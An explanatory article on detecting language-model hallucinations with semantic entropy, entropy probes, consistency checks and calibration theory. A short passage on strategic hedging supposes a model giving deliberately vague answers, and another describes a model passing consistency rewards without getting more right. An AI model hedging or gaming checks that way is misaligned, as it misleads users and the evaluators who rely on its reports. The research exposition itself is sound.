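# Probes trained on semantic entropy and answer agreement

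## Background: detecting wrong answers without knowing the right ones

Large language models sometimes answer a question with a statement that is fluent, specific and false. Researchers call this a hallucination, and in most experiments the word covers any answer that a grader marks wrong. Hallucinations are easy to find when the right answers are known, but often they aren't. One alternative is to ask the model the same question several times, since answers that differ in meaning suggest that the model has no firm basis for any of them. Semantic entropy measures this disagreement. It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more meanings. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal activations as it processes the question once, which avoids the repeated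 asking.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn. The first answer alone gives no reason for doubt, but because the three disagree, a reader can tell that at least two are wrong without knowing the true date. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that such errors persist in state-of-the-art systems.

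### Samples and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Because the draws are random, a second run can draw a different token at the first uncertain word and end in a different answer. Each complete run is called a sample.

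The temperature $T$ controls how random the sampling is. If the next word is "June" with probability 0.6 and "July" with probability 0.4 at $T=1$, the split becomes 0.69 to 0.31 at $T=0.5$ and 0.55 to 0.45 at $T=2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the model picks "June" almost every time. Ten samples at a very low temperature would therefore probably agree even if the probabilities at $T=1$ were close. Kossen and colleagues sample at $T=1$, where the share of samples that give an answer estimates the probability the model assigns to it.

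Their example is the capital of France. A model that has learned the answer returns Paris every time, while one that hasn't might return Naples, Rome and Berlin. Disagreement is a sign that an answer may be wrong, but it doesn't necessarily reveal the right one. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The word has one D, so a majority vote would have been wrong.

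### Hidden states, probes and AUROC

Between the question and the answer lies a great deal of arithmetic. A language model consists of layers, and at every layer and every token position it holds a vector of numbers, the hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some quantity from hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. Most are linear. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the hidden state $h$ by a learned weight, adds the products up with a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

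$$p = \sigma(\theta^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Training adjusts only the weights $\theta$ and the constant $b$. Running the trained probe requires almost no extra computation, because the model computes $h$ anyway. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information in a simple form, but not that the model uses it.

Training an accuracy probe requires labels for whether each of the model's answers was correct. A semantic entropy probe is instead trained to predict whether the model's sampled answers agree, so nobody has to judge which answers are right.

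Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* as a ranking probability. For a hallucination detector, it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two right answers score 0.5 and 0.2. There are six pairs of one wrong and one right answer, and the wrong answer scores higher in all of them except 0.4 against 0.5. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

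AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. A high AUROC therefore doesn't determine where to set the threshold for flagging an answer or how many false alarms to expect. It can also overstate how well a detector works because, as Lin and colleagues point out, a score that merely tracks answer length will look predictive wherever length and correctness are correlated.

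### When there are no labels

Grading takes work even when an answer key exists. For sentence-long answers, Kossen and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each one with the reference, but GPT-4 can also make mistakes. They do without such labels partly because they are expensive and noisy. In a specialised field, the grader has to be an expert, and an accuracy probe may need new labels when it is used on a new kind of question.

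Correct answers are sometimes unavailable. A forecast can't be checked until the outcome is known. A model may also outperform the people who check it, and then their labels reflect what they believe, including their mistakes. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) also raise the conceptual problem that there is no well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows.

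Consistency checks are the usual substitute for known answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) relies on the fact that correct answers to related questions must be consistent with each other, even when nobody knows what they are. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. In general, a person picks a relation $P$ between questions that guarantees a relation $Q$ between their true answers. If the questions satisfy $P$ and the model's answers violate $Q$, at least one answer is wrong.

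Such checks can catch errors even in systems far more capable than the people running them. In chess positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. Fluri and colleagues applied such transformations to 200,000 positions and gave them to Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays well above human level. In 0.6% of the positions, its evaluation changed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). When asked in 2023 to forecast future events, GPT-4 gave probabilities more than 0.2 apart for paraphrases of the same question in 12.5% of cases. OpenAI's models show some randomness even at temperature zero, but when the researchers repeated the identical question four times, they found that this randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the large inconsistencies.

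Violating a consistency check proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Passing doesn't prove that any answer is right, since two answers can agree and both be false. Success on one check also doesn't reliably carry over to others. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its negation. The rate of large violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on the negation check, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on the paraphrase check. The experiment was small and used prompts rather than training, and the researchers treat it as slight evidence. Still, it is an early sign that pressure to pass a particular check does not necessarily make a model more coherent overall, let alone more correct.

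### Contrast-consistent search and its critics

Consistency can also supply the training signal for a probe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did this with a method called contrast-consistent search. They turn each yes-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and take the model's hidden state for each. They subtract the average hidden state of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and likewise for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. A linear probe then assigns the two statements probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, and training minimises

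$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

averaged over all the questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second rules out the lazy solution of giving 0.5 to both.

The formula uses no labels, yet the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for reading the answer off the model's own output probabilities and 83.7% for a probe with access to labels. In one test, the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one. The output accuracy of UnifiedQA, one of the models, dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, the formula does not determine which end of the scale means "true". For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading scored better, although they also describe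 a way to decide without labels.

Farquhar and colleagues objected that nothing in the formula is specific to truth. Let $h$ be any yes-no property of the questions, coded as 0 or 1, even one unrelated to truth. If $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$, the first term is $[h - h]^2 = 0$ and the second is $\min\{h, 1-h\}^2 = 0$, so a probe for $h$ gets the best possible score. The theorem shows that such solutions exist, but it does not show that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them.

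Farquhar and colleagues appended "Banana" or "Shed" at random to movie reviews and ran the method on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, which is chance, and in a substantial number of runs the probe perfectly separated the reviews ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In a less contrived version, the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The interpretation of these results is open to argument, and Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probes might only be detecting whether two words in the prompt match.

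Later work partly explains the failure. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) found that the second term not only blocks the lazy solution but also pulls the probe towards directions in which the hidden states vary a lot. This helps when truth is the most prominent difference in the data and hurts otherwise. Their reformulation removes the dependence on random starting values, which had made accuracy vary between runs on some datasets. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes normalising clusters of hidden states separately to reduce the influence of distracting features.

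Unsupervised methods can still track something other than correctness. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) edited maths problems to include a character who agrees with a randomly chosen solution, and most of the methods they tested lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. On political statements, nearly all the methods tracked the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. They also warn that without labels, such failures can go unnoticed.

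### A target measured from samples

Semantic entropy probes avoid this problem. Contrast-consistent search looks for a feature that fits a pattern truth should satisfy, but other features may fit it too. Kossen and colleagues instead sample ten answers to each training question, measure how much their meanings vary, and train the probe to predict that measurement. A random "Banana" at the end of a prompt would be of little use to the probe unless it also predicted how much the answers vary. The probe may still rely on some surface trait of the questions that correlates with disagreement, but anyone can check its predictions by sampling answers to new questions, which, like the training, requires no answer key.

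These probes are trained to predict disagreement among a model's answers rather than error, so even a perfect probe would miss a falsehood that the model repeats in all ten samples. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained on semantic entropy failed to separate incorrect from correct answers where probes trained on correctness labels succeeded. The match between entropy and correctness was especially weak on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. In favor of entropy probes, Kossen and colleagues argue that variation in a model's answers should be easier to predict from its hidden states than correctness, because variation is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the outside world. Both points can be true, and which matters more in practice depends on how often models are wrong in the same way every time.

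### Honest doubt and strategic hedging

A model can also decline to commit to an answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Abstaining helps the reader only if it reflects the model's actual doubt. If a model's samples would scatter over three different birthdays, the reply "I don't know" expresses honest doubt. But another model might name Paris in every sample when pressed for a single word, yet ordinarily describe the capital of France as "a major European city" because it learned in training that vague replies are never marked wrong. This is strategic hedging, which earns reward or passes a check whatever the model's actual doubt.

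Training incentives can lead a model either to guess or to abstain. Let a correct answer score 1 point, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" $r$ points. Answering with a chance $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average, so abstaining scores better whenever $p$ is below $r$. Many benchmarks set $r$ to zero, and Kalai and colleagues stress in their 2025 paper that guessing is then always better than abstaining. If $r$ rises from 0.3 to 0.7, a model with an even chance of being right should switch from answering to abstaining, though its uncertainty has not changed. At $r = 1$, a model can do no better than refuse every question, which makes it error-free but useless. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in practice, tuning the reward for abstention directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and fewer hallucinations.

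Ten sampled answers agree equally well whether they are all correct, all refusals, or all the same mistake. Probes trained on agreement therefore raise two questions. One is how well they predict hallucination, especially compared with accuracy probes. The other is whether agreement is still a useful target after consistency training, in which developers reward a model for agreeing with itself across samples or rewordings. The second question is more awkward because the reward affects the disagreement the probe learns to predict, and a model can earn it without getting more answers right.

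## Computing the training target from repeated answers

Probes on disagreement are usually trained to predict semantic entropy. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty*, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) revised the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in Nature. To compute it, researchers sample several answers to a question, group the answers that mean the same thing, and take the entropy of the distribution over groups.

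Without the grouping, the score would mostly measure how much the wording varies. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. If all three strings count as different, the entropy is 0.94, the same as if the second answer were "Rome". If the two Paris answers count as one, the entropy drops to 0.33.

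### Grouping answers by meaning

Two answers belong in the same semantic cluster if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. Entailment in one direction is not enough, because "1 October 1998" entails "1998" but "1998" does not entail "1 October 1998". Entailment can also depend on the question. "Paris" is not a claim on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris". The software therefore puts the question in front of both answers and passes the pair to an entailment model, which returns "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". It then swaps the answers and runs the model again. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a model with 1.5 billion parameters fine-tuned for this task. For sentence-long answers, Farquhar and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 instead, because its judgements agreed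 well with those of human raters.

The clustering is greedy, meaning it never revisits a decision. The first answer starts the first cluster. The procedure compares each later answer with the first member of each existing cluster in turn, and adds it to a cluster if the two answers entail each other. If the answer matches none, it starts a new cluster. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so the procedure makes at most 45 comparisons, and only nine if all ten answers mean the same thing.

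This shortcut assumes that if A means the same as B and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Entailment models' judgments don't always follow this rule. A lenient model might label "late 1998" as equivalent to both "October 1998" and "December 1998" but label October and December as different. If "late 1998" comes first, all three answers land in one cluster and the entropy is 0, but if "October 1998" comes first, "December 1998" gets its own cluster and the entropy is 0.64. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the order can matter but found no noticeable problem, since most of the cases they inspected were clear-cut.

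### From clusters to a number

Let $x$ be the question and $s$ an answer made of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$. The probability of the answer is the product of its token probabilities, and the probability of a meaning $C$ is the sum over all the answers that express it:

$$p(s\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},x),\qquad p(C\mid x)=\sum_{s\in C}p(s\mid x)$$

Semantic entropy is the entropy of this distribution over meanings:

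$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{C}p(C\mid x)\log p(C\mid x)$$

Nobody can list every possible answer, so the sum has to run over the $K$ clusters that turn up in the sample. A second difficulty is length. If every token has probability 0.8, a five-token answer has probability 0.33 and a ten-token answer 0.11, although the model was equally sure of each word. Farquhar and colleagues therefore replace $p(s\mid x)$ with its length-normalised version $\tilde p(s\mid x)=p(s\mid x)^{1/n}$, which is 0.8 for both answers. These values no longer behave like probabilities, because two such answers already add up to 1.6. Dividing by the total repairs this:

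$$\hat p(C_k\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{s\in C_k}\tilde p(s\mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{s\in C_j}\tilde p(s\mid x)},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(x)\approx-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat p(C_k\mid x)\log\hat p(C_k\mid x)$$

Farquhar and colleagues concede that length normalisation has little theoretical justification, though it has worked reasonably well in practice.

The discrete version does without token probabilities, which some companies don't reveal for their models. It simply counts. If $n_k$ of the $N$ sampled answers fall into cluster $k$, then

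$$\hat p_k=\frac{n_k}{N},\qquad H=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat p_k\log\hat p_k$$

Suppose a model answers ten times which European country has fado as its national music. Six answers amount to Portugal, three to Spain and one to Italy. With natural logarithms, which give the entropy in units called nats,

$$H=-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)=0.31+0.36+0.23=0.90$$

Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten different meanings would give $\ln 10$, or 2.30. Since $e^{0.90}$ is about 2.5, the 6/3/1 split is as uncertain as an even choice among about 2.5 meanings. The score moves in steps because ten answers can form only 42 combinations of cluster sizes. The smallest entropy above zero is 0.33, which occurs when nine answers agree and one differs.

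Kossen and colleagues use the discrete version as the training target for their probes. Their printed formula for the cluster probability divides by $K$, the number of clusters, instead of $N$, the number of generations. This must be a slip, since they describe the probability as the fraction of generations in the cluster. With $K=3$, the 6/3/1 split would give "fractions" of 2, 1 and 1/3 and an entropy of −1.02, but entropy can't be negative. The fractions add up to one only with $N$ in the denominator, and Farquhar and colleagues also divide by the number of samples.

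The original 2023 estimator has a different flaw. Kuhn and colleagues took the unweighted average of $-\log p(C_k\mid x)$ over the clusters, so a meaning that appears once counts as much as one that appears six times. For the 6/3/1 split with counted shares, that average is 1.34, while the entropy is 0.90. Averaging over the ten samples instead gives the correct value. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) does this explicitly, counting each answer as often as it occurs.

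In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared cluster distributions computed with and without token probabilities and found them nearly identical on average. Token probabilities helped mainly when the sample included a very rare meaning, because they reduced its weight.

### How many samples

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of entropy. A model that gives its main answer 90% of the time will give it in all ten samples 35% of the time, so a model with an estimated entropy of zero may still sometimes give other answers. The number of samples also caps the estimate, at 2.30 nats for ten samples and 4.61 for a hundred.

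McCabe and colleagues measured the shortfall by treating the entropy of 100 samples as the truth. Across five models with up to 12 billion parameters, estimates from ten samples were too low on average. The gap was widest on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that may have several right answers, where the root-mean-square error was about 1.3 to 1.4 nats. In *Mind the Unseen Mass*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the error in the number of distinct meanings, also relative to 100 samples. It averaged 4.2 with five samples, 3.7 with ten, 2.7 with 25 and 1.5 with 50.

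Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species they have missed, and their corrections can be applied here. The Good–Turing method uses the share of answers whose meaning appeared only once to estimate the total probability of unseen meanings. In the 6/3/1 example, that share is one in ten, so the estimated coverage is 0.9. The Chao–Shen estimator multiplies each cluster's share by this coverage and gives extra weight to meanings that a sample of ten could easily have missed, which raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.06. McCabe and colleagues modified this estimator, and their version came closer to the 100-sample value than the uncorrected estimate did for every combination of five models and four datasets.

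A more accurate entropy estimate does not always detect wrong answers better. Pan and colleagues developed a correction that made the count of meanings more accurate at every sample size they tested. It also detected wrong answers best with five samples, but with ten, the uncorrected entropy had a slightly higher average AUROC (0.705 against 0.694). If an estimator is too low by a similar amount on every question, the order of the questions hardly changes, so the AUROC hardly changes either. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 samples and saw no significant gain beyond ten. For a probe's training labels, a small sample probably does the most harm at low entropy, where questions with real but rare alternative answers look the same as questions with none.

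### Temperature

Semantic entropy also depends on the sampling temperature. Using Meta's OPT models, Kuhn and colleagues found that entropy separated right from wrong answers best at $T=0.5$. Lower temperatures produced too little variety, and higher ones made the answers less accurate. At $T=1.5$, many answers were nonsensical strings of words from the accompanying passage, and the entailment model judged only 61% of pairs correctly, compared with more than 92% at lower temperatures.

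Later results favour higher temperatures. Farquhar and colleagues sample at $T=1$ while excluding the least likely tokens, and report that the details of the sampling scheme made little difference. In a comparison in *Inv-Entropy* (2025), semantic entropy's detection score rose from 0.55 at $T=0.3$ to 0.70 at $T=1$ and 0.77 at $T=1.4$. *HACK* (2025) reports that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 increased the number of Mistral hallucinations that looked certain. These findings needn't contradict the earlier ones, since models differ in how widely they spread their probabilities, so a temperature that produces useful variety in one may produce gibberish in another.

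In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) fit a single temperature for each model on a calibration set. They find that the resulting entropy detects errors better than entropy computed at the usual fixed temperatures. However, their fitting procedure uses reference answers, so a target built this way would no longer be label-free.

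Raising the temperature does not always raise entropy. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) gives a toy example in which a higher temperature makes the output as a whole less random. The first token is a choice between two nearly equally likely options, one followed by an almost fixed second token and the other by a highly random one. If the option with the random second token is slightly more likely, raising the temperature shifts some samples to the other option. This can remove more randomness at the second token than it adds at the first.

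### The entailment model

The entailment model determines which answers count as the same, and a single mistake can raise a question's entropy above zero. Kuhn and colleagues checked DeBERTa against 300 hand-labelled samples from each of two datasets. It was right on 92.7% of the samples from TriviaQA and about 95% of those from CoQA, whose questions refer to a passage. McCabe and colleagues ran a harder test on questions with many acceptable answers. When a human annotator found only one meaning among the responses, a newer version of DeBERTa judged 89% of pairs equivalent and GPT-4o-mini judged 80% equivalent. The remaining pairs were false splits, which make the answering model look less certain than it is.

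Whether two answers belong in the same cluster is sometimes a matter of judgement. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, for which some sampled answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. A reader who only wanted the year would say these answers all agree, but strict two-way entailment put them in separate clusters, and the method wrongly flagged a hallucination.

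False merges occur too. *Anchor and Check* (2026) compared entailment clustering with the simpler method of matching short answers word for word after cleaning up the text. Compared with string matching, entailment lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 points on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a collection of real search queries. In an audit of 200 merged pairs, 8% were clearly wrong. The comparison used only one small entailment model, but it suggests that string matching may do just as well for answers of a word or two.

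Entailment models work very badly on computer code. *Functional Entropy* (2026) reports that entailment-based clustering put all the sampled programs into one cluster for more than 80% of Python and SQL tasks, and the resulting entropy was close to useless for finding faulty code. Whether two programs look alike doesn't determine whether they behave alike. Grouping programs by what they do instead produced a much broader range of cluster counts. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) build a probe's training target this way in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*. They compare programs through symbolic execution, which traces what a program would do for whole classes of inputs instead of running it on one input at a time, and then compute semantic entropy from the resulting clusters. Multiple-choice answers don't need to be compared like this, because the chosen letter already identifies the cluster.

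### Other scores from the same samples

Entropy is only one way to summarise the clustered answers. The simplest alternative is the share of the largest cluster, $\max_k \hat p_k$. Another is the probability that two sampled answers, drawn at random with replacement, agree by falling in the same cluster. Both fall in cluster $k$ with probability $\hat p_k^2$, so the probability that they agree is $\sum_k \hat p_k^2$. For the 6/3/1 split, this probability is $0.36+0.09+0.01=0.46$.

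| Cluster sizes | Entropy (nats) | Largest share | Chance that two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 9/1 | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 5/5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 6/3/1 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.46 |
| 6/1/1/1/1 | 1.23 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| ten different | 2.30 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The scores rank answer splits the same way at the extremes but differ in between. By largest share, a 6/3/1 split is more certain than an even split between two answers, while entropy and the chance of agreement rank the even split as more certain. The largest share also doesn't depend on how the remaining answers are divided, so it is the same for 6/3/1 and 6/1/1/1/1. The better choice depends on whether the user cares more about the strength of the leading answer or the number of competing answers.

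Other methods skip the clusters and measure distance directly. An embedding model turns each answer $i$ into a vector $e_i$, and texts with similar content receive vectors that point in similar directions. The spread of the answers is then

$$1-\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

or one minus the average similarity of all pairs. *BEACON* (2026) combines this quantity with the variance of the vectors and their mean and maximum distance from the model's main answer. Embeddings register partial similarity, which clusters can't, but two answers may be close in topic and still contradict each other.

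Embeddings can also obscure differences between answers because the answers share a question. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) embedded the written reasoning behind 128 answers to each question. Similarities for the same question all lay between 0.88 and 0.99 because every text discussed the same subject. After they subtracted the average vector for the question, the similarities ranged from −0.68 to 0.64, and the differences between lines of reasoning became visible.

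*Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) turns the clusters into a multiple-choice question for the model. The model first uses greedy decoding (always choosing the most likely next token) to produce the answer to be judged, then samples a few more answers. An entailment model groups them under a looser rule than mutual entailment, so that answers can share a cluster as long as neither contradicts the other. "1998" and "1 October 1998" could therefore stay together. Each cluster becomes an option, with "None of the above" added at the end. In the fado example, the options would be Portugal, Spain, Italy and none of these. The same model is then given the question, and the score is the probability it assigns, for its next token, to the letter of the option containing the answer being judged. A high score means confidence, whereas high entropy means uncertainty. Cluster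 size does not enter the score, so an answer that appeared once in ten samples can receive a high score if the model picks it when given the alternatives.

Sampling and grouping both improve performance. For Qwen2.5-32B on TriviaQA, the full method reached an AUROC of 0.940. The AUROC fell to 0.874 when each sample was treated as a separate option, because the probability was then divided among compatible answers, and to 0.890 when the model was given only the answer to be judged. The method requires access to the model's output probabilities. Cao and colleagues also use the score as a training target for probes, either directly or thresholded at 0.5.

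### Scores for questions and scores for answers

Semantic entropy has a single value for each question. In the fado example, it is 0.90 whether the user receives Portugal, which six of the ten samples support, or Italy, which only one supports. Agreement is calculated for the given answer as the share of samples in the same cluster, which is 0.6 for Portugal and 0.1 for Italy. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) similarly distinguishes global from local measures and argues that detecting hallucinations requires local information about each generated answer.

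The difference matters because experiments usually grade a single answer. Farquhar and colleagues compute entropy from samples at $T=1$ but grade a separate answer produced at $T=0.1$, which they treat as the model's best attempt. That answer need not come from the largest cluster. Suppose a model gives "Portugal" with probability 0.4, "Spain" with 0.3 and "It's Spain" with 0.3. Greedy decoding can return Portugal even though Spain is the more probable meaning. Entropy is the same whichever answer is returned, but agreement with Portugal is only 0.4. Returning an answer from the cluster with the highest confidence avoids this mismatch, and Lamb and colleagues found that it made the confidence score better at separating right from wrong answers.

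Agreement with a given answer is also less affected by clustering mistakes. As *Anchor and Check* points out, a false merge affects a comparison with one answer only if it involves that answer, but it can change several of the cluster sizes used to compute entropy. Entropy, however, is available before the user has received any answer. It can flag questions the model is likely to get wrong, which suits a probe that reads the hidden state at the end of the question.

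Entropy can flag only arbitrary errors. Farquhar and colleagues call these confabulations, which are false claims that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may correctly answer KRAS G12C on one run and wrongly answer KRAS G12D on the next. Both answers have the same entropy, so it flags the correct one as strongly as the wrong one.

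Neither score distinguishes doubt from a question that has many right answers. If a model is asked to "Name a continent" and gives a different one of the seven each time, its answers have high entropy and low agreement even though every answer is correct. Neither score detects a false answer that the model repeats in every sample, either. Clustered Self-Assessment could in principle catch it, because the model can still choose "None of the above". But with only one cluster, the model has no other answers to compare, and it would have to reject an answer it has just given ten times.

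## Why agreement can track correctness without labels

Counting how often a model's answers agree requires no answer key, so if agreement predicts correctness, the connection must come from the model's training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) trace it to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. They argue that pretraining tends to produce models that repeat an answer about as often as that answer is right. Although no one labels the answers, the text contains correct answers to many questions, and the training loss penalises a model for giving them low probability.

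### Semantic confidence and semantic calibration

The account starts from a collapsing function $B$, which takes a question $x$ and an answer $z$ and returns the answer's meaning. It plays the part that clustering plays in semantic entropy, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" get the same value. As before, the probability of a meaning $k$, here written $\pi_x(k)$, is the total probability of all the answers that express it. Semantic confidence is the probability of the most likely meaning, $k^*$. In practice the share of the largest cluster estimates it, so the fado example with its 6/3/1 split has a semantic confidence of 0.6. A model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if, at every confidence level $c$,

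$$\Pr\left[\text{the correct answer has meaning }k^*\mid \pi_x(k^*)=c\right]=c$$

For example, among questions with 70% confidence, the top answer has to be right on 70% of them. The definition applies to any $B$, even one that sorts answers by their first letter. A model may be calibrated for one $B$ and not for another.

### Miscalibration as a missed gain

Suppose a model has 70% semantic confidence on a group of questions, but its top answer is right on only 60% of them. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that a simple rule would then lower the model's loss: whenever semantic confidence is 70%, make every wording of the top answer less likely. The loss on a question is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the reference answer. If the rule brings the top meaning down to 60%, every wording of it shrinks by a factor of 0.6/0.7, and all other answers grow by a factor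 of 0.4/0.3. The average loss changes by

$$-0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7}-0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}=0.092-0.115=-0.023$$

nats per question. Had the top answer been right 70% of the time, the same rule would have raised the loss by 0.022.

In general, a rule of this kind assigns a number $\tau$ to each confidence level, multiplies the probability of every answer in the top class by $e^\tau$, and rescales so that the probabilities add to one. In the example, $e^\tau$ is 0.64. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated for $B$ if and only if no such rule lowers its expected loss. The theorem holds for any model, any collapsing function and any distribution of questions.

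They also prove an approximate version, whose bound implies that if confidence and accuracy differ by $\varepsilon$ on average, some rule lowers the loss by at least $2\varepsilon^2$. For the ten-point gap above, that is 0.02 nats, just under the actual gain. For a one-point gap it is only 0.0002 nats, so training probably does little to correct small errors, and we should expect approximate calibration at best.

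### Does pretraining find the gain?

Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that no easily learned correction would improve a base model, meaning one that has had no training beyond pretraining. An earlier theorem about neural networks partly supports this. If small networks can represent a set of corrections, then none of those corrections would improve a somewhat larger network that has the lowest possible loss. Real training may not reach that loss, however.

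The assumption is fairly weak, since it concerns only easy improvements and doesn't require the model to be the best possible. It also fits how language model developers work, since they watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training while the error rate falls, even if the loss gets worse, which may be why some classifiers are badly overconfident.

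The questions must also resemble the pretraining text. That text is so varied that a model may behave as if it had been trained specifically on each common type of question, such as trivia. Nakkiran and colleagues expect exceptions, such as TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

### What the model has to know before it answers

The rule in the example changes the probability of whole answers, but a language model can only change one token at a time. To make Paris-type answers less likely, it has to adjust its very first word. Nakkiran and colleagues derive the adjustment. Each candidate for the next token has its probability multiplied by

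$$1+(e^\tau-1)\,g$$

and then rescaled, where $g$ is the probability that the answer will end up in the top class if that token comes next.

Suppose the top answer in the earlier example, with the drop from 70% to 60%, is Paris. If the first token is "Paris", $g$ is 1 and the factor is 0.64. For "Rome", $g$ is 0 and the factor is 1. For "It's", which leaves the chance of a Paris answer at 70%, $g$ is 0.7 and the factor is 0.75. After rescaling, "Paris" becomes 14% less likely and "Rome" a third more likely, while the probability of "It's" doesn't change. The correction for answers that start with "It's" comes at a later token.

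The model can carry out the rule only if $g$, the probability that its answer will end in each meaning, is available before it writes anything. Here, "available" means that a small amount of extra computation could recover these probabilities from what the model has already computed. This doesn't require information about which answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given the values of $g$, a small circuit can compute the corrected token probabilities. The correction is therefore easy to express, but the proof doesn't show that a model would learn it in training, so this link too has only partial support.

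The experiments use a simplified condition, which applies only before the model generates its first token. At that point, it must be easy for the model to learn to predict the whole distribution over its answers' meanings from the question alone. A base model should be calibrated on questions that meet this condition. Researchers can check the condition without labels, even though calibration depends on which answers are correct.

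They tested this with low-rank adapters, small sets of trainable weights added to a model. They used five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and three styles of answer. For each combination, they sampled 50 answers to each question in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, and trained an adapter to produce the final answers directly from the question. They then measured how far the adapter's answer distribution was from the model's own on 2,000 held-out questions. When the two were close, the model's calibration error was also small. The adapter matched poorly when the model reasoned step by step, and when the smallest model answered in full sentences. These results agree with the theory, but they are only 15 data points from one model family and one dataset, and much of the pattern is a difference between reasoning and answering directly.

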